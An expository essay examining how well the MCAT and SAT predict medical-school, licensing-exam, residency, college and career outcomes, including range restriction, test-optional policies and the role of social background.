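In the AAMC's data, adding the MCAT to college grades raised the correlation with preclinical performance from 0.54 to 0.65. A study at the Lebanese American University found almost no gain. In *Evaluating the Influence of MCAT Scores on Medical Student Selection and Performance*, Cherfane, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) calculated two admission scores for each of 349 students whom the school had admitted with MCAT scores. One was the school's actual score, which gave the MCAT a weight of 30 to 35%.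 The other used only college grades and interviews. The correlation with average grades over four years of medical school was 0.63 for the score with the MCAT and 0.62 for the score without it.

Differences in method could explain some of the gap between these results. The AAMC's combined figure uses the weights that best predict each outcome, while a committee chose the weights at the Lebanese school. The school's score also included interviews, which may capture some of what the MCAT measures. The school had used that score to select its students, which makes the MCAT look less useful among them, as in the Google example. Cherfane and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no outcomes for rejected applicants.

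They also split the students into thirds by the admission score that included the MCAT. In the bottom third, where admission decisions are closest, that score correlated only 0.12 with later grades, against 0.28 for the score without the MCAT. They suggest that the MCAT may add nothing for borderline students. But splitting by the score with the MCAT narrows the range of that score within each third more than the range of the other score, which biases the comparison against the MCAT.

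### Licensing exams

To practice in the United States, medical students take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 covers the sciences underlying medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers clinical medicine. Students usually take Step 2 CK in their fourth year.

Donnon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the MCAT and Step 1, well above their figure for preclinical grades. For the current exam, the AAMC reports a median correlation of 0.54 with Step 2 CK. *Standardized Admission Tests Are Not Biased*, an article in the magazine *Skeptic*, says the correlation with licensing exams is "greater than .6" and cites *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Nathan Kuncel and Sarah Hezlett. That figure is about right for Step 1 and somewhat high for Step 2 CK.

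Independent studies can seem much less favorable to the MCAT. Gauer, Wolff and Jackson (2016), in *Do MCAT scores predict USMLE scores?*, studied 1,065 students from five graduating classes at the University of Minnesota who had taken the older MCAT. The exam's three sections together explained 17.7% of the variance in Step 1 scores and 12.0% of the variance in Step 2 CK scores. A reader comparing this 12% with the 0.54 reported elsewhere might conclude that one of the studies is wrong.

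The Minnesota figures are lower mostly because they are squared correlations and cover only admitted students. The correlations themselves are 0.42 for Step 1 and 0.35 for Step 2 CK. Correcting these for range restriction, with a U of 1.43, raises them to 0.55 and 0.47, a little below the meta-analysis's 0.60 for Step 1 and the AAMC's 0.54 for Step 2 CK.

Among students who entered US medical schools from 2020 to 2022, 76% of those with MCAT scores of 498 to 501 passed Step 1 on the first attempt, compared with 97% of those with scores of 514 to 517. Within the 498 to 501 band, 83% of students with a college grade average of at least 3.8 passed, compared with 68% of those with an average between 3.2 and 3.39. Most students who fail Step 1 pass it later, and 97% of all entrants who took it eventually passed. Because 99% of students pass Step 2 CK on the first attempt, passing it does little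 to distinguish between them.

Schools also admitted fewer than a quarter of applicants who scored 498 to 501, and presumably chose the ones with other strengths, so the 76% is probably higher than it would be if they had admitted everyone with those scores.

Most of the MCAT's predictive power seems to come from the sections that test knowledge. In the 2007 meta-analysis, the biological sciences section was the best single predictor of Step 1 scores, with a correlation of 0.48. Raman, Lukmanji and colleagues at the University of Calgary (2019) found in *Does the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) predict licensing examination performance* that this section also predicted which students passed the Canadian licensing exam. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, which combined six long-running studies of UK medical students, similarly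 found that school exam results predicted later performance better than aptitude tests did. Someone who has already learned a lot of biology has a head start on learning more, and has also shown that they will study.

Test-taking skill may also explain part of the correlation between MCAT and USMLE scores, since both exams are long, timed and mostly multiple-choice. To separate that skill from knowledge, researchers need a measure of performance that isn't an exam.

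### Clinical rotations

In the later years of medical school, students rotate through hospital departments in blocks called clerkships. They take a national exam in each subject and get a grade that combines exam scores with doctors' evaluations of their work on the ward. In the AAMC's data, MCAT scores correlated 0.61 with exam scores and 0.43 with grades.

The MCAT might predict clinical grades less well than exam scores because doctors' evaluations are noisy, as supervisors' ratings are at work. Many people instead read the difference as a sign that the MCAT predicts less well as students move from exams to care. The passage of time can't be the reason, since students take the exams and earn the grades during the same rotations. *A measurement perspective on affirmative action in U.S. medical education* (2013) argues that once analysts correct for unreliable measures of performance, the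 MCAT and college grades are clearly useful predictors of clinical as well as intellectual performance throughout medical school.

For noise alone to turn 0.61 into 0.43, clerkship grades would have to be about half as reliable as clerkship exams. That is possible for ratings by busy doctors. The AAMC's table provides a check, because random error in clerkship grades should shrink every predictor's correlation by the same proportion. The MCAT's correlation fell by 30% between the exams and the clerkship grades. If noise were the only cause, the correlation of college grades should also have fallen by 30%, from 0.50 to 0.35, but it fell only to 0.42.

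Noise probably explains some of the drop, and the rest seems to come from something the MCAT shares with exams but not with ward work. The correlation for college grades may drop less because they too come from many teachers over several years, and reflect turning up and working steadily. This check is rough because the figures are medians from slightly different sets of schools, and a few hundredths either way would change the size of the effect. But clerkship grades include exam scores, so the MCAT's correlation with the doctors' evaluations alone is probably below 0.43.

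The Lebanese study points in the same direction using objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which students move between stations and examiners score skills such as communicating with a patient. OSCE results in the first two years correlated 0.48 with the admission score without the MCAT and 0.37 with the score that included it. Noise in OSCE scores would have lowered both figures. The way the school selected its students may have made the MCAT look less predictive here, but the same selection applied to course grades, which the two scores predicted equally well.

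A likely cause of the gap is that removing the MCAT gives more weight to college grades and, in most years, to interviews. Other studies have found that interviews made up of many short, separately scored stations predict clinical performance. Those interviews resemble an OSCE, much as a work sample resembles a job.

### Residency

After medical school, new doctors spend several years in residency, training in one specialty while treating patients under supervision. There is little direct evidence on how well the MCAT predicts performance at this stage. Cherfane and colleagues report that a 2015 study by Saguil and colleagues found no significant association between MCAT scores and program directors' evaluations of first-year residents. They also count *The predictive validity of three versions of the MCAT* (Callahan, Hojat and colleagues, 2010) among the reports with similar findings. That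 much larger study followed 7,859 students from 36 classes at Jefferson Medical College.

There is far more research on the licensing exams, because residency programs use those scores to choose residents. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* (Lombardi, Chidiac and colleagues, 2023) covers 92 studies across all specialties and sorts them by whether the scores predicted each outcome. The table counts the studies that found a relationship and those that didn't.

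| Measure of residents' performance | Step 1 | Step 2 CK |
|---|---|---|
| Passing or scoring well on specialty board exams | 24 yes, 5 no | 20 yes, 4 no |
| Exams during residency | 28 yes, 5 no | 23 yes, 1 no |
| Supervisors' ratings on national competency scales ("milestones") | 3 yes, 5 no | 2 yes, 5 no |
| Other evaluations by faculty and program directors | 5 yes, 5 no | 5 yes, 1 no |

This count is crude because it gives a study of 34 residents the same weight as a study of thousands and doesn't show how strong a relationship was. One surgery study counts as a "yes" for Step 1 with a correlation of 0.04, and another study appears on both sides of the Step 1 count for faculty evaluations. Still, the exams clearly predict scores on later exams. In one internal medicine program, Step 2 CK scores had correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 with scores on residents' annual exams.

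In a 2021 study of emergency medicine residents, however, Step 2 CK scores correlated only 0.02 to 0.12 with the milestone ratings that the study examined. The correlations were lowest for professionalism and communication. The study used national data, so small samples don't explain the weak correlations. Correcting for a rating reliability of 0.50 would raise a correlation of 0.12 only to 0.17. To raise it to 0.50, the reliability would have to be about 0.06, and ratings that unreliable would contain almost no information about the residents.

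Some studies that found no significant correlation are uninformative. A 2005 study scored about 34 residents on how they handled patients played by actors. The correlation with Step 1 scores was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. But with so few residents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.50, so the study can't show whether Step 1 predicts this skill well or not at all.

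A few studies looked at residents' actual work. In radiology, residents with higher Step 1 scores had fewer major discrepancies in the scans they read while on call. In an internal medicine program, Step 2 CK scores predicted patients' assessments of their doctors, but Step 1 scores didn't. Each finding comes from a single study, and Lombardi and colleagues consider 92 studies in three decades too few for such important exams. Since January 2022, Step 1 has reported only pass or fail, so programs can no longer rank applicants by their scores on it.

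### Patients

Researchers have also linked patients' outcomes to their doctors' scores on licensing and board exams, which doctors take years after the MCAT.

*The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) examined about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, it found that patients had roughly 4% lower mortality for each standard deviation (about 20 points) their doctor scored higher on Step 2 CK, a licensing exam. These doctors had trained abroad, so most had probably never taken the MCAT.

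*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors for up to 12 years. All had taken a licensing exam in which they examined and talked to people playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had about 1.4 times the rate of complaints that regulators upheld. The United States had a similar exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, but its sponsors suspended it during the pandemic and dropped it in 2021.

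The most informative study on whether test scores' predictive power fades is *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024). It covered nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors and about 455,000 hospital stays of older Americans. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the board certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' milestone ratings of the same doctors showed no significant relationship with deaths. Several of the researchers work for the board that runs the exam. The study is also observational, so better-scoring doctors may differ in ways the adjustments missed.

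If that result is right, the weak correlations between exams and ratings are partly due to flaws in the ratings, which are a poor standard for judging a test if they don't predict whether patients survive. The fall from 0.61 to 0.43, or to nearly zero in residency, would then not show that exams have little to do with care. But ratings do cover things that death rates miss, such as how a doctor treats colleagues or frightened families.

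It's tempting to join the links. The MCAT predicts Step 2 CK, and Step 2 CK predicts survival, so the MCAT should predict survival. But correlations don't have to carry over like this. If test A correlates with exam B, and exam B with outcome C, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

r(AB) · r(BC) ± √((1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

The MCAT correlates 0.54 with Step 2 CK. If Step 2 CK correlated 0.30 with the quality of a doctor's care (an invented figure), the MCAT's own correlation with care could be anything from −0.64 to 0.96. If the MCAT were related to care only through what Step 2 CK measures, its correlation with care would be the product of the two, 0.16. Under that last assumption, and using the 4% figure from Pennsylvania, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on the MCAT would go on to have patients with about 2% lower mortality.

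Whether the assumption holds depends on why scores on the two exams are correlated. If the main reason is that some people are good at multiple-choice exams, while patients benefit from the clinical knowledge students gain between the exams, MCAT scores could have no relationship with survival. If the reason is that people who learn science well also learn medicine well, the 2% is a reasonable guess. It could even be low, since such people might keep learning after their last exam. Studies that start from Step 2 CK or a board exam can't distinguish these cases. To do so, researchers would need to link doctors' MCAT scores directly to their patients' records.

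## The SAT: college records and later careers

Most research on the SAT looks only at how well scores predict college grades, often just those from the first year. Colleges record grades for everyone, so the studies are very large, and there is little dispute that SAT scores predict grades. The debate is about incremental validity, meaning how much the SAT adds to the high school grades that admissions officers already have. For decades, most studies found that high school grades predict college grades better than the SAT does, but recent research at some of the most selective American colleges found the opposite.

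### The Ivy-Plus study

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, combined admissions files and transcripts from several of the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Their main analysis covers 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. They converted scores on the ACT, a rival admission test, to the SAT scale and predicted each student's first-year grade average (out of 4.0) from test scores and high school grades. They held constant gender, race, family income and other details, such as whether the student was a recruited athlete.

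Students with an SAT score of 1600 had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher than students with 1200 (about the 75th percentile nationally), a difference of close to one standard deviation. Each extra 100 points on the SAT was also associated with a 6.5 percentage point lower chance of getting a C+ or worse in any course. A high school average of 4.0 rather than 3.2 predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points in college, although those averages are about as far apart among applicants as SAT scores of 1600 and 1200.

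Without the background controls, test scores explained 19% of the variance in first-year grades (a correlation of about 0.43), and high school grades explained 5% (about 0.22). The top-half chance is 64% for test scores and 57% for high school grades. Adding high school grades to test scores raised the explained variance only from 18.6% to 18.9%.

Friedman and colleagues also tested calibration, meaning whether students from different groups with the same score perform equally well in college. If the SAT underrated poorer students, they would get better college grades than richer classmates with the same score, but they did not. At a score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had an average college GPA 0.03 points lower than other students, a difference that was not statistically significant. Low-income students averaged 0.04 points lower, students whose parents had not graduated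 from college 0.07 lower, and students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups 0.11 lower.

The researchers conclude that the test has no calibration bias against disadvantaged students. "Equally well" is only roughly right for the last group, since the study would predict a difference of 0.11 points from a gap of about 100 SAT points. The check also assumes college grades are fair. If college exams put the same students at a disadvantage for the same reasons, their scores and grades would both be too low, and the comparison would not reveal the bias.

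### High school grades at the University of California

Much of the evidence for high school grades as a predictor of college performance comes from the University of California (UC), a public system with nine undergraduate campuses. *Validity Of High-School Grades In Predicting Student Success Beyond The Freshman Year* (Geiser and Santelices, 2007) covers 79,785 students who entered UC between 1996 and 1999. The main outcome it predicts is average grades over four years. At the time, the SAT I was the general exam, and the SAT II was a set of separate tests in writing, math and other subjects. Every prediction in the table also used parents' education, family income and the state's ranking of the student's high school.

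| Predictors | Variance in four-year grades explained |
|---|---|
| SAT I | 13.4% |
| SAT II | 16.9% |
| High school grades | 20.4% |
| High school grades and SAT I | 24.7% |
| High school grades, SAT I and SAT II | 26.5% |

High school grades were the strongest predictor at every campus, in every entering class and in every group of majors. They were also the best predictor of graduating within four years, which only about 40% of UC students did.

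Geiser and Santelices warn against relying on test scores to decide individual cases. With all the predictors, a student with a predicted average of 3.0 has a 95% chance of ending up between 2.21 and 3.79, a margin of 0.79 either way. Without the tests, the margin is 0.82. High school grades and family background don't narrow it much either. Guessing the UC average for every student would give a margin of about 0.92, which grades and background together reduce only to 0.82.

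In 2020 a task force of UC's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, got a different result from newer data. *University of California admissions and the SAT* (Rothstein, 2026) cites figures from the task force's appendices. Rothstein is a Berkeley economist who opposes bringing the test back. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the SAT had first-year grades 0.38 standard deviations higher. The same difference in high school grades was associated with first-year grades 0.22 standard deviations higher. When the task force compared students with similar family backgrounds, high schools, campuses and majors, both figures were 0.34. Rothstein says that even in this analysis the SAT is the weaker predictor among similar students, but the figures he cites are equal.

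Between the two studies, in 2001, UC revised its minimum requirements so that high school grades counted for roughly three quarters of the formula. As in the Google example, selecting more heavily on grades would make them look less predictive among the students admitted, and Rothstein thinks this may explain the task force's result. The College Board also changed the SAT between the studies, moving it closer to what schools teach and adding a writing section. Writing had been the most predictive test in the older UC data.

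### Why the studies disagree

Friedman and colleagues note that test scores tend to be better predictors, relative to high school grades, at more selective colleges. By contrast, they cite Allensworth and Clark's 2020 study of Chicago public school students, in which high school grades strongly predicted graduating from college within six years and ACT scores barely did.

At Dartmouth College, the SAT alone explained 22% of the variance in first-year grades, while high school grades alone explained 9% (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*). Grade inflation is one likely reason for the gap. Dartmouth's applicants in 2017 and 2018 had an average high school grade of 3.84 out of 4.0, and when nearly everyone is close to the maximum, grades can't separate good students from outstanding ones.

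Range restriction at the admissions stage doesn't seem to explain the gap between the SAT and high school grades. SAT scores were 1.17 times as spread out among Dartmouth's applicants as among the students who enrolled, and high school grades were 1.24 times as spread out. Correcting for this with Pearson's formula raises the SAT's correlation with first-year grades from 0.47 to 0.53, and that of high school grades from 0.30 to 0.36. This is a rough check, because the formula treats Dartmouth as if it selected on one measure at a time. But most of the narrowing in high school grades probably happens before admissions, because few students with mediocre grades apply to Dartmouth.

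Rothstein doubts that grade inflation has made grades useless at UC. More than two thirds of Berkeley's applicants have averages above 4.0, but these averages are weighted to give extra points for advanced courses, and they still vary a good deal. However, Geiser and Santelices had earlier found that unweighted averages predict college performance better than weighted ones, so the extra variation from weighting may not be very informative.

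The results also depend on which students researchers compare, because a 3.8 means different things at different high schools. When Friedman and colleagues compared only students from the same high school, the difference in college grades associated with one extra point of high school average rose from 0.10 to 0.15, while the difference associated with 100 SAT points hardly changed. Ivy-Plus colleges choose among applicants from high schools all over the world. UC chooses mostly among applicants from California high schools, and its 2007 study adjusted for each school's ranking, so high school grades were easier to compare there. Holding family background constant usually reduces the SAT's predictive power, since some of that power comes from differences in background, as Rothstein's *College performance predictions and the SAT* found in older UC data.

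High school grades and test scores probably also measure partly different things. Friedman and colleagues point out that grades reflect factors such as attendance over several years, whereas a test covers one day, and everyone in the data showed up for it. The information in grades may matter more at a college where many students drop out than at one where nearly everyone finishes.

### Students who choose hard courses

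Both sides in this dispute measure college performance by grade average, which doesn't account for how hard the courses were. A student who gets a B in organic chemistry may have done better work than one who gets an A in an easier course. If students with high test scores and good high school grades tend to choose harder courses, their college averages will understate how well they did, and test scores and high school grades will look like worse predictors than they are.

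Berry and Sackett measured the size of this effect in *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity*. They had more than 5 million grades from 167,816 students, and predicted grades in individual courses instead of overall averages, so each grade was compared only with others in the same course. SAT scores and high school grades together accounted for 44 to 62% of the variance in course grades. The share was 30 to 40% lower when they predicted first-year or cumulative averages. If the true share is 50%, a study that uses averages will find 30 to 35%, and the correlation will appear to be 0.55 to 0.59 instead of 0.71.

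The 2007 UC results may show the same problem. SAT II math scores had a slightly negative weight in predicting four-year grades across all students, but a clearly positive weight among biology, math and physical science majors. This is probably mostly because math matters more in those subjects, but we would also expect this pattern if people who are good at math choose majors with strict grading.

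Course choice can't explain the whole gap between UC's 26.5% and Berry and Sackett's range. Correcting UC's figure for a loss of 30 to 40% raises it to about 38 to 44%, which only just reaches the bottom of that range. Berry and Sackett's result also combines test scores and high school grades, so it doesn't settle which predicts better. It does mean that both sides of that debate have been understating how much colleges can know about applicants in advance.

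### Graduation, earnings and elite jobs

There is much less evidence about what happens after college. The best-known study is by the economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman, who followed Ivy-Plus applicants and students into their early careers. Deming describes the results in *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* (2024). The chance of attending a top graduate school rose from 10% to 20% as SAT scores went from 1300 to 1600, but only from 13% to 15% as high school averages went from 3.3 to 4.0. SAT scores also predicted earnings among students with similar backgrounds and high school grades, but high school grades had no relation to earnings among students with similar backgrounds and test scores.

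These results are less solid than those for college grades. The study's earnings measure is a forecast of future income, not a record of what people earned over a career. Graduate programs often choose students partly by exam scores, so the SAT may predict admission partly because people who do well on one exam tend to do well on the next, as with the MCAT and medical licensing exams. None of these outcomes measures how well people did their jobs. Being hired by a prestigious firm reflects recruiters' judgment, which can be wrong.

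The comparison also matters for high school grades, which seem to predict careers poorly among students from different schools and a good deal better among students from the same one. Rothstein cites the study's appendix, which covers jobs at prestigious firms. There, the coefficient on high school grades rose from 0.037 to 0.156 when the researchers compared students of the same race, gender, family income and high school, while the SAT's fell from 0.207 to 0.131.

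Deming also discusses an objection from Sharad Goel, a colleague at Harvard. Applications include a student's courses, activities and essays as well as an average grade, and a large enough statistical model might predict success so well from these that the SAT would add nothing. Deming thinks that even if this is true, using the model would be a bad way to choose students. For example, the model might favor applicants with A grades in college-level courses because they do especially well. Some high schools don't offer those courses, whereas every applicant can take the SAT.

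### Test-optional admissions

When the pandemic closed testing centers in 2020, most colleges that required the SAT or ACT went "test-optional", so applicants could choose whether to send scores. Compass Education Group, a consulting company that Deming cites, tracks more than 400 selective colleges. The number requiring a test fell from 268 before the pandemic to 17 in May 2023. By March 2025, eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had reinstated a test requirement, including MIT, which did so in 2022, and Dartmouth, which announced its return in early 2024. Brown, Harvard, Stanford and Yale were among the universities that cited the findings of Friedman and colleagues.

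According to those findings, students who didn't send scores got first-year grades similar to those of classmates who had scored about 1300, well below the average.

Some disadvantaged applicants to Dartmouth may have hurt their chances by withholding good scores. Under the test-optional policy, 46% of applicants withheld their scores. About a fifth of those had already sent them when they took the test, so Sacerdote and colleagues could see scores that the admissions officers had ignored. Among disadvantaged applicants with 1420 or more, Dartmouth admitted 10.2% of those who submitted their scores and 2.9% of those who didn't. Admissions officers judge a score against the applicant's circumstances, so a 1420 from a struggling high school impresses them. Most applicants don't know this, and they can look up the median score of enrolled students, 1520, and conclude that theirs is too low.

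Rothstein replies that test-optional admission also helped disadvantaged applicants with low scores, who could withhold them, and that these applicants probably outnumbered the high scorers by more than three to one. He roughly calculates that the policy increased the total number of disadvantaged students Dartmouth accepted. He assumes that submitting scores raised a high scorer's chance of admission by 4 percentage points and lowered a low scorer's by 1 point. The 2025 working paper by Sacerdote and colleagues has larger figures, 7.3 and 1.3 points, which make the gains and losses nearly cancel. The effect on the total is therefore uncertain, but the policy probably shifted places from higher-scoring disadvantaged applicants to lower-scoring ones.

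### The University of California reconsiders

In 2020 UC's Academic Senate recommended keeping the tests, but the Regents, who govern the university, voted unanimously to drop them, according to CapRadio's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026). UC went further than most by becoming "test-blind", meaning admissions officers ignore SAT and ACT scores.

The task force had warned that more students would drop out and that first-year grades would fall. Zinshteyn (2026), in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*, reports that neither happened. Graduation rates have risen slightly, more students return for a second year, and average first-year grades have risen since 2021. But grade averages are a weak measure of preparation, for the reasons Berry and Sackett identified. They can rise because professors grade more generously or because students take easier courses.

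Many professors say their students are less prepared. According to the Miami Herald, a faculty group at UC San Diego reported in November 2025 that the number of entering students with math skills below high school level had grown roughly thirtyfold in five years. In May 2026 more than 2,000 of UC's about 26,000 faculty signed a letter asking the university to restore test requirements in science and engineering admissions, and more than 900 in the humanities and social sciences signed a similar one in June.

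Rothstein answers that preparation has declined across the country. Today's average eighth grader would have been at about the 35th percentile in math in 2013. Enrollment in pre-calculus at the University of Southern California, which is test-optional, has doubled in a few years. These figures make it hard to blame the whole decline on UC's policy, but they don't show that the policy had no effect. A test with a math section would very likely have identified most of the applicants who could not do middle school math. It is harder to estimate how many applicants with low scores who would do well at UC would lose their places if the tests came back.

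Friedman and Rothstein presented their evidence to the Regents on November 17, 2026, the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026) reports. Friedman said that students with strong high school grades but low scores are more likely to struggle. Rothstein said that the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities had risen from 20% to 26% at Berkeley between 2019 and 2025, and from 22% to 26% at UCLA. The Academic Senate is due to make a recommendation by June 2027, but only the Regents can restore the tests. Students applying for fall 2027 don't need scores, according to the University of California's *Undergraduate admissions policies*.

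The Senate is also considering the Smarter Balanced test, which California's public schools already give to all 11th graders. Rothstein says it predicts college performance about as well as the SAT and has smaller gaps between racial and income groups. Deming, who defends admissions tests, supports the idea too. He sees nothing special about the SAT and mainly wants colleges to have one test that every applicant has taken.

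## How much of a score's predictive power comes from social background

Many critics of the SAT accept that it predicts grades but object to the reason it does. *The Role of Admissions Test Scores, Socioeconomic Status, and High School Grades* (Zwick, 2012) quotes Lani Guinier, a Harvard law professor who thought the SAT should be called a "wealth test". That could mean that richer students score higher. It could also mean that the test underestimates poorer students, so that a poor student with a 1200 would tend to earn better college grades than a rich student with the same score. Or it could mean that scores predict grades only because a privileged upbringing raises both.

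Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way. For example, a tape measure shows that men are taller than women on average, but that difference is not evidence that the tape is faulty.

### Score gaps

Richer students score higher on the SAT. In Zwick's figures for nearly a million people who took the test in 2011 and reported their family income, those from families earning over $200,000 averaged 586 in math, and those from families earning under $20,000 averaged 460. The gap between these groups was more than one standard deviation in every section. Racial gaps are also large. In the College Board's *2025 SAT Suite Annual Report* (2025), the average total score was 1229 for Asian students, 1077 for White students, 928 for Hispanic students and 904 for Black students.

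Some critics attribute the SAT gap between richer and poorer students to content that wealthier students are more likely to know, or to coaching that their families can buy. Zwick checked both ideas against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what children learn in school. NAEP doesn't report scores for individual students or schools, so nobody has a reason to coach for it. Students too well off for subsidized lunches still scored 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the rest. This is good evidence that most of the SAT gap reflects differences in what students have learned. Coaching may still have some effect, but we can't measure it by subtracting the NAEP gap from the SAT gap, because the SAT figures compare the two ends of the income range and the NAEP figures compare two halves of the student population.

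High school grades seem much less tied to social background than test scores are. The University of California (2020) calculated that parents' income, parents' education and ethnicity together accounted for 43% of the variance in its applicants' SAT and ACT scores in 2016, but only 11% of the variance in their high school grades. In the late 1990s the figures were 26% and 5%. The university attributed about a third of the increase for test scores to disparities between California high schools, and the rest to changes in who applied. It found no support for the claim that the tests had become more racially biased.

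The contrast arises partly because teachers grade students against their classmates. Schools in poor areas also give out As, so grades don't reflect some differences between schools that a national test measures. Zwick and Jennifer Green showed this with more than 60,000 White students. Across all high schools, family income correlated 0.24 with SAT math scores and 0.10 with high school grades. Within the same school, the correlation with math scores fell to 0.15, while the correlation with grades stayed at 0.10. Unreliable grades probably account for some of the remaining difference.

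### Calibration

Friedman and colleagues found that the SAT doesn't underrate disadvantaged students at Ivy-Plus colleges. Studies of more typical colleges have usually found that Black and Latino students earn lower grades than their test scores and high school grades predict.

Zwick and Igor Himelfarb tested this with about 71,000 students at 34 colleges. When they predicted first-year grades from high school grades alone, Black students' actual averages were 0.25 points lower than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 4, and Latino students' were 0.20 lower. These errors fell to 0.12 and 0.09 when they added SAT scores, and to 0.09 and 0.03 when they added a measure of how well off each student's high school was. Zwick thinks the predictions were too high because schools in poorer areas offer a weaker education and grade less strictly, and about 70% of the Black and Latino students had attended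 such schools.

Even a fair test would produce some overprediction, because luck affects scores. Suppose two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations in true skill and the test has a reliability of 0.90. If a student from each group gets the same score, the best estimate of each student's true skill is a tenth of the way from that score to their own group's average. The estimate for the student from the lower-scoring group is therefore 0.08 standard deviations lower. With a validity of 0.50, that becomes 0.04 standard deviations of college grades, or about 0.03 grade points, so luck can't account for most of the 0.12-point overprediction.

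*Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* dismisses predictive bias as fiction. That is too strong, because consistently overpredicting a group's grades is also miscalibration, though it raises a different fairness problem from the one critics usually have in mind. The errors also don't show why the grades were lower than predicted. For example, students who work long hours to pay rent may get worse grades than equally prepared classmates.

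### Confounding and mediation

A *confounder* is a third factor that influences both the score and the outcome, and so creates or inflates their correlation. Suppose rich parents pay for lessons in test-taking tricks and cover living costs so that their children don't need jobs during college. Test scores would then correlate with college grades even if the test measured no academic skill.

In *mediation*, by contrast, family background is still behind the correlation, but it works through a skill that the test measures. Suppose rich parents send their children to schools that teach a lot of algebra, the test measures algebra correctly, and students who know algebra do well in college physics. Someone might think it unfair that other children didn't learn algebra, but the score would still be a good guide to who will pass physics.

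Researchers usually examine the role of background by comparing students with similar backgrounds. If score (x), outcome (y) and background (z) are all in standard deviations from their averages, then the slope of the outcome on the score, holding background constant, is

adjusted slope = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / (1 − r_xz²)

The numerator removes the part of the correlation that runs through background, and the denominator is the share of the variance in scores that background doesn't explain. Suppose scores correlate 0.45 with college grades and 0.40 with background. If background correlates 0.20 with grades, the adjusted slope is (0.45 − 0.08)/0.84, or 0.44, almost the same as without the control. If background correlates 0.40 with grades, the adjusted slope is (0.45 − 0.16)/0.84, or 0.35, nearly a quarter lower than without the control.

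Confounding depends on whether background predicts grades beyond what the score already captures. A strong correlation between scores and background isn't enough to show this, since it was 0.40 in both cases. If background affected grades only through the skills that the test measures, it would correlate 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 with grades, and the adjusted slope would still be 0.45. If background instead correlates 0.40 with grades, it must also affect them in some other way, and the unadjusted slope includes part of that effect.

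That other route could be money for rent, but it could also be skills that the test misses or measures with error. Suppose background correlates 0.50 with academic skill, skill correlates 0.60 with grades, and background affects grades in no other way. If the test has a reliability of 0.80, scores correlate 0.54 with grades, and the standardized slope falls from 0.54 to 0.50 after controlling for background. It falls without any confounding, because background contains some information about skill that the noisy test lost. The fall is therefore an upper limit on this kind of confounding, as long as the study has measured background well. The same arithmetic applies to AI benchmarks with release date in place of background, because newer models tend to do better on almost everything.

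### Two studies that seem to disagree

*College performance predictions and the SAT* (Rothstein, 2004) argues that no assumption about how colleges choose students can justify the methods of most SAT studies. Rothstein devised a different method and applied it to University of California data. He found that the SAT contributed about 20% less to predicting first-year grades than the usual methods imply. Much of the SAT's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographics of students' high schools, and the part of the score unrelated to those demographics predicted grades notably less well.

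*The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships* (2012), by a University of Minnesota team led by Paul Sackett, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Among 143,606 students at 110 colleges, the SAT improved predictions based on high school grades by nearly the same amount after the team controlled for socioeconomic status. The team got the same result from 41 colleges and from University of California data that earlier researchers had used to study the role of background, so differences between colleges can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

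An earlier report on the 41 colleges gives figures that we can check against the formula. Sackett, Kuncel and colleagues (2009), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Relationship between the SAT® and Freshman GPA*, found that socioeconomic status correlated 0.42 with SAT scores. The SAT's correlation with first-year grades was 0.47, and fell to 0.44 after they controlled for socioeconomic status. The 0.44 is a partial correlation, which divides the same numerator by a different quantity:

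partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If family background affected grades only through what the SAT measures, it would correlate 0.42 × 0.47 = 0.20 with grades. The partial correlation between scores and grades would then be 0.44, because comparing students with similar backgrounds narrows the range of scores. The small reported drop is therefore about what we would see if family background did not confound the relationship.

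Saul Geiser, a Berkeley researcher, and Richard Atkinson, a former University of California president, criticized the 2009 report for leaving out high school grades, which the 2012 study included. Geiser also reviewed an early version of the 2012 paper for another journal. According to Inside Higher Ed, he objected that the College Board had paid for research on its own test. Sackett, who also consulted for the College Board, said it had not interfered. A later study by members of the same group, *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Freshman Grade Relationships* (2016), found that controlling for socioeconomic status only slightly weakened the relationship between SAT scores and freshman grades within each racial and gender group.

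University of California analysts, working separately from Sackett's group, found that test scores and high school grades together explained 5 to 11 percentage points more of the variance in first-year grades than high school grades alone. Their figure does not control for social background, so it doesn't show where the added predictive power comes from.

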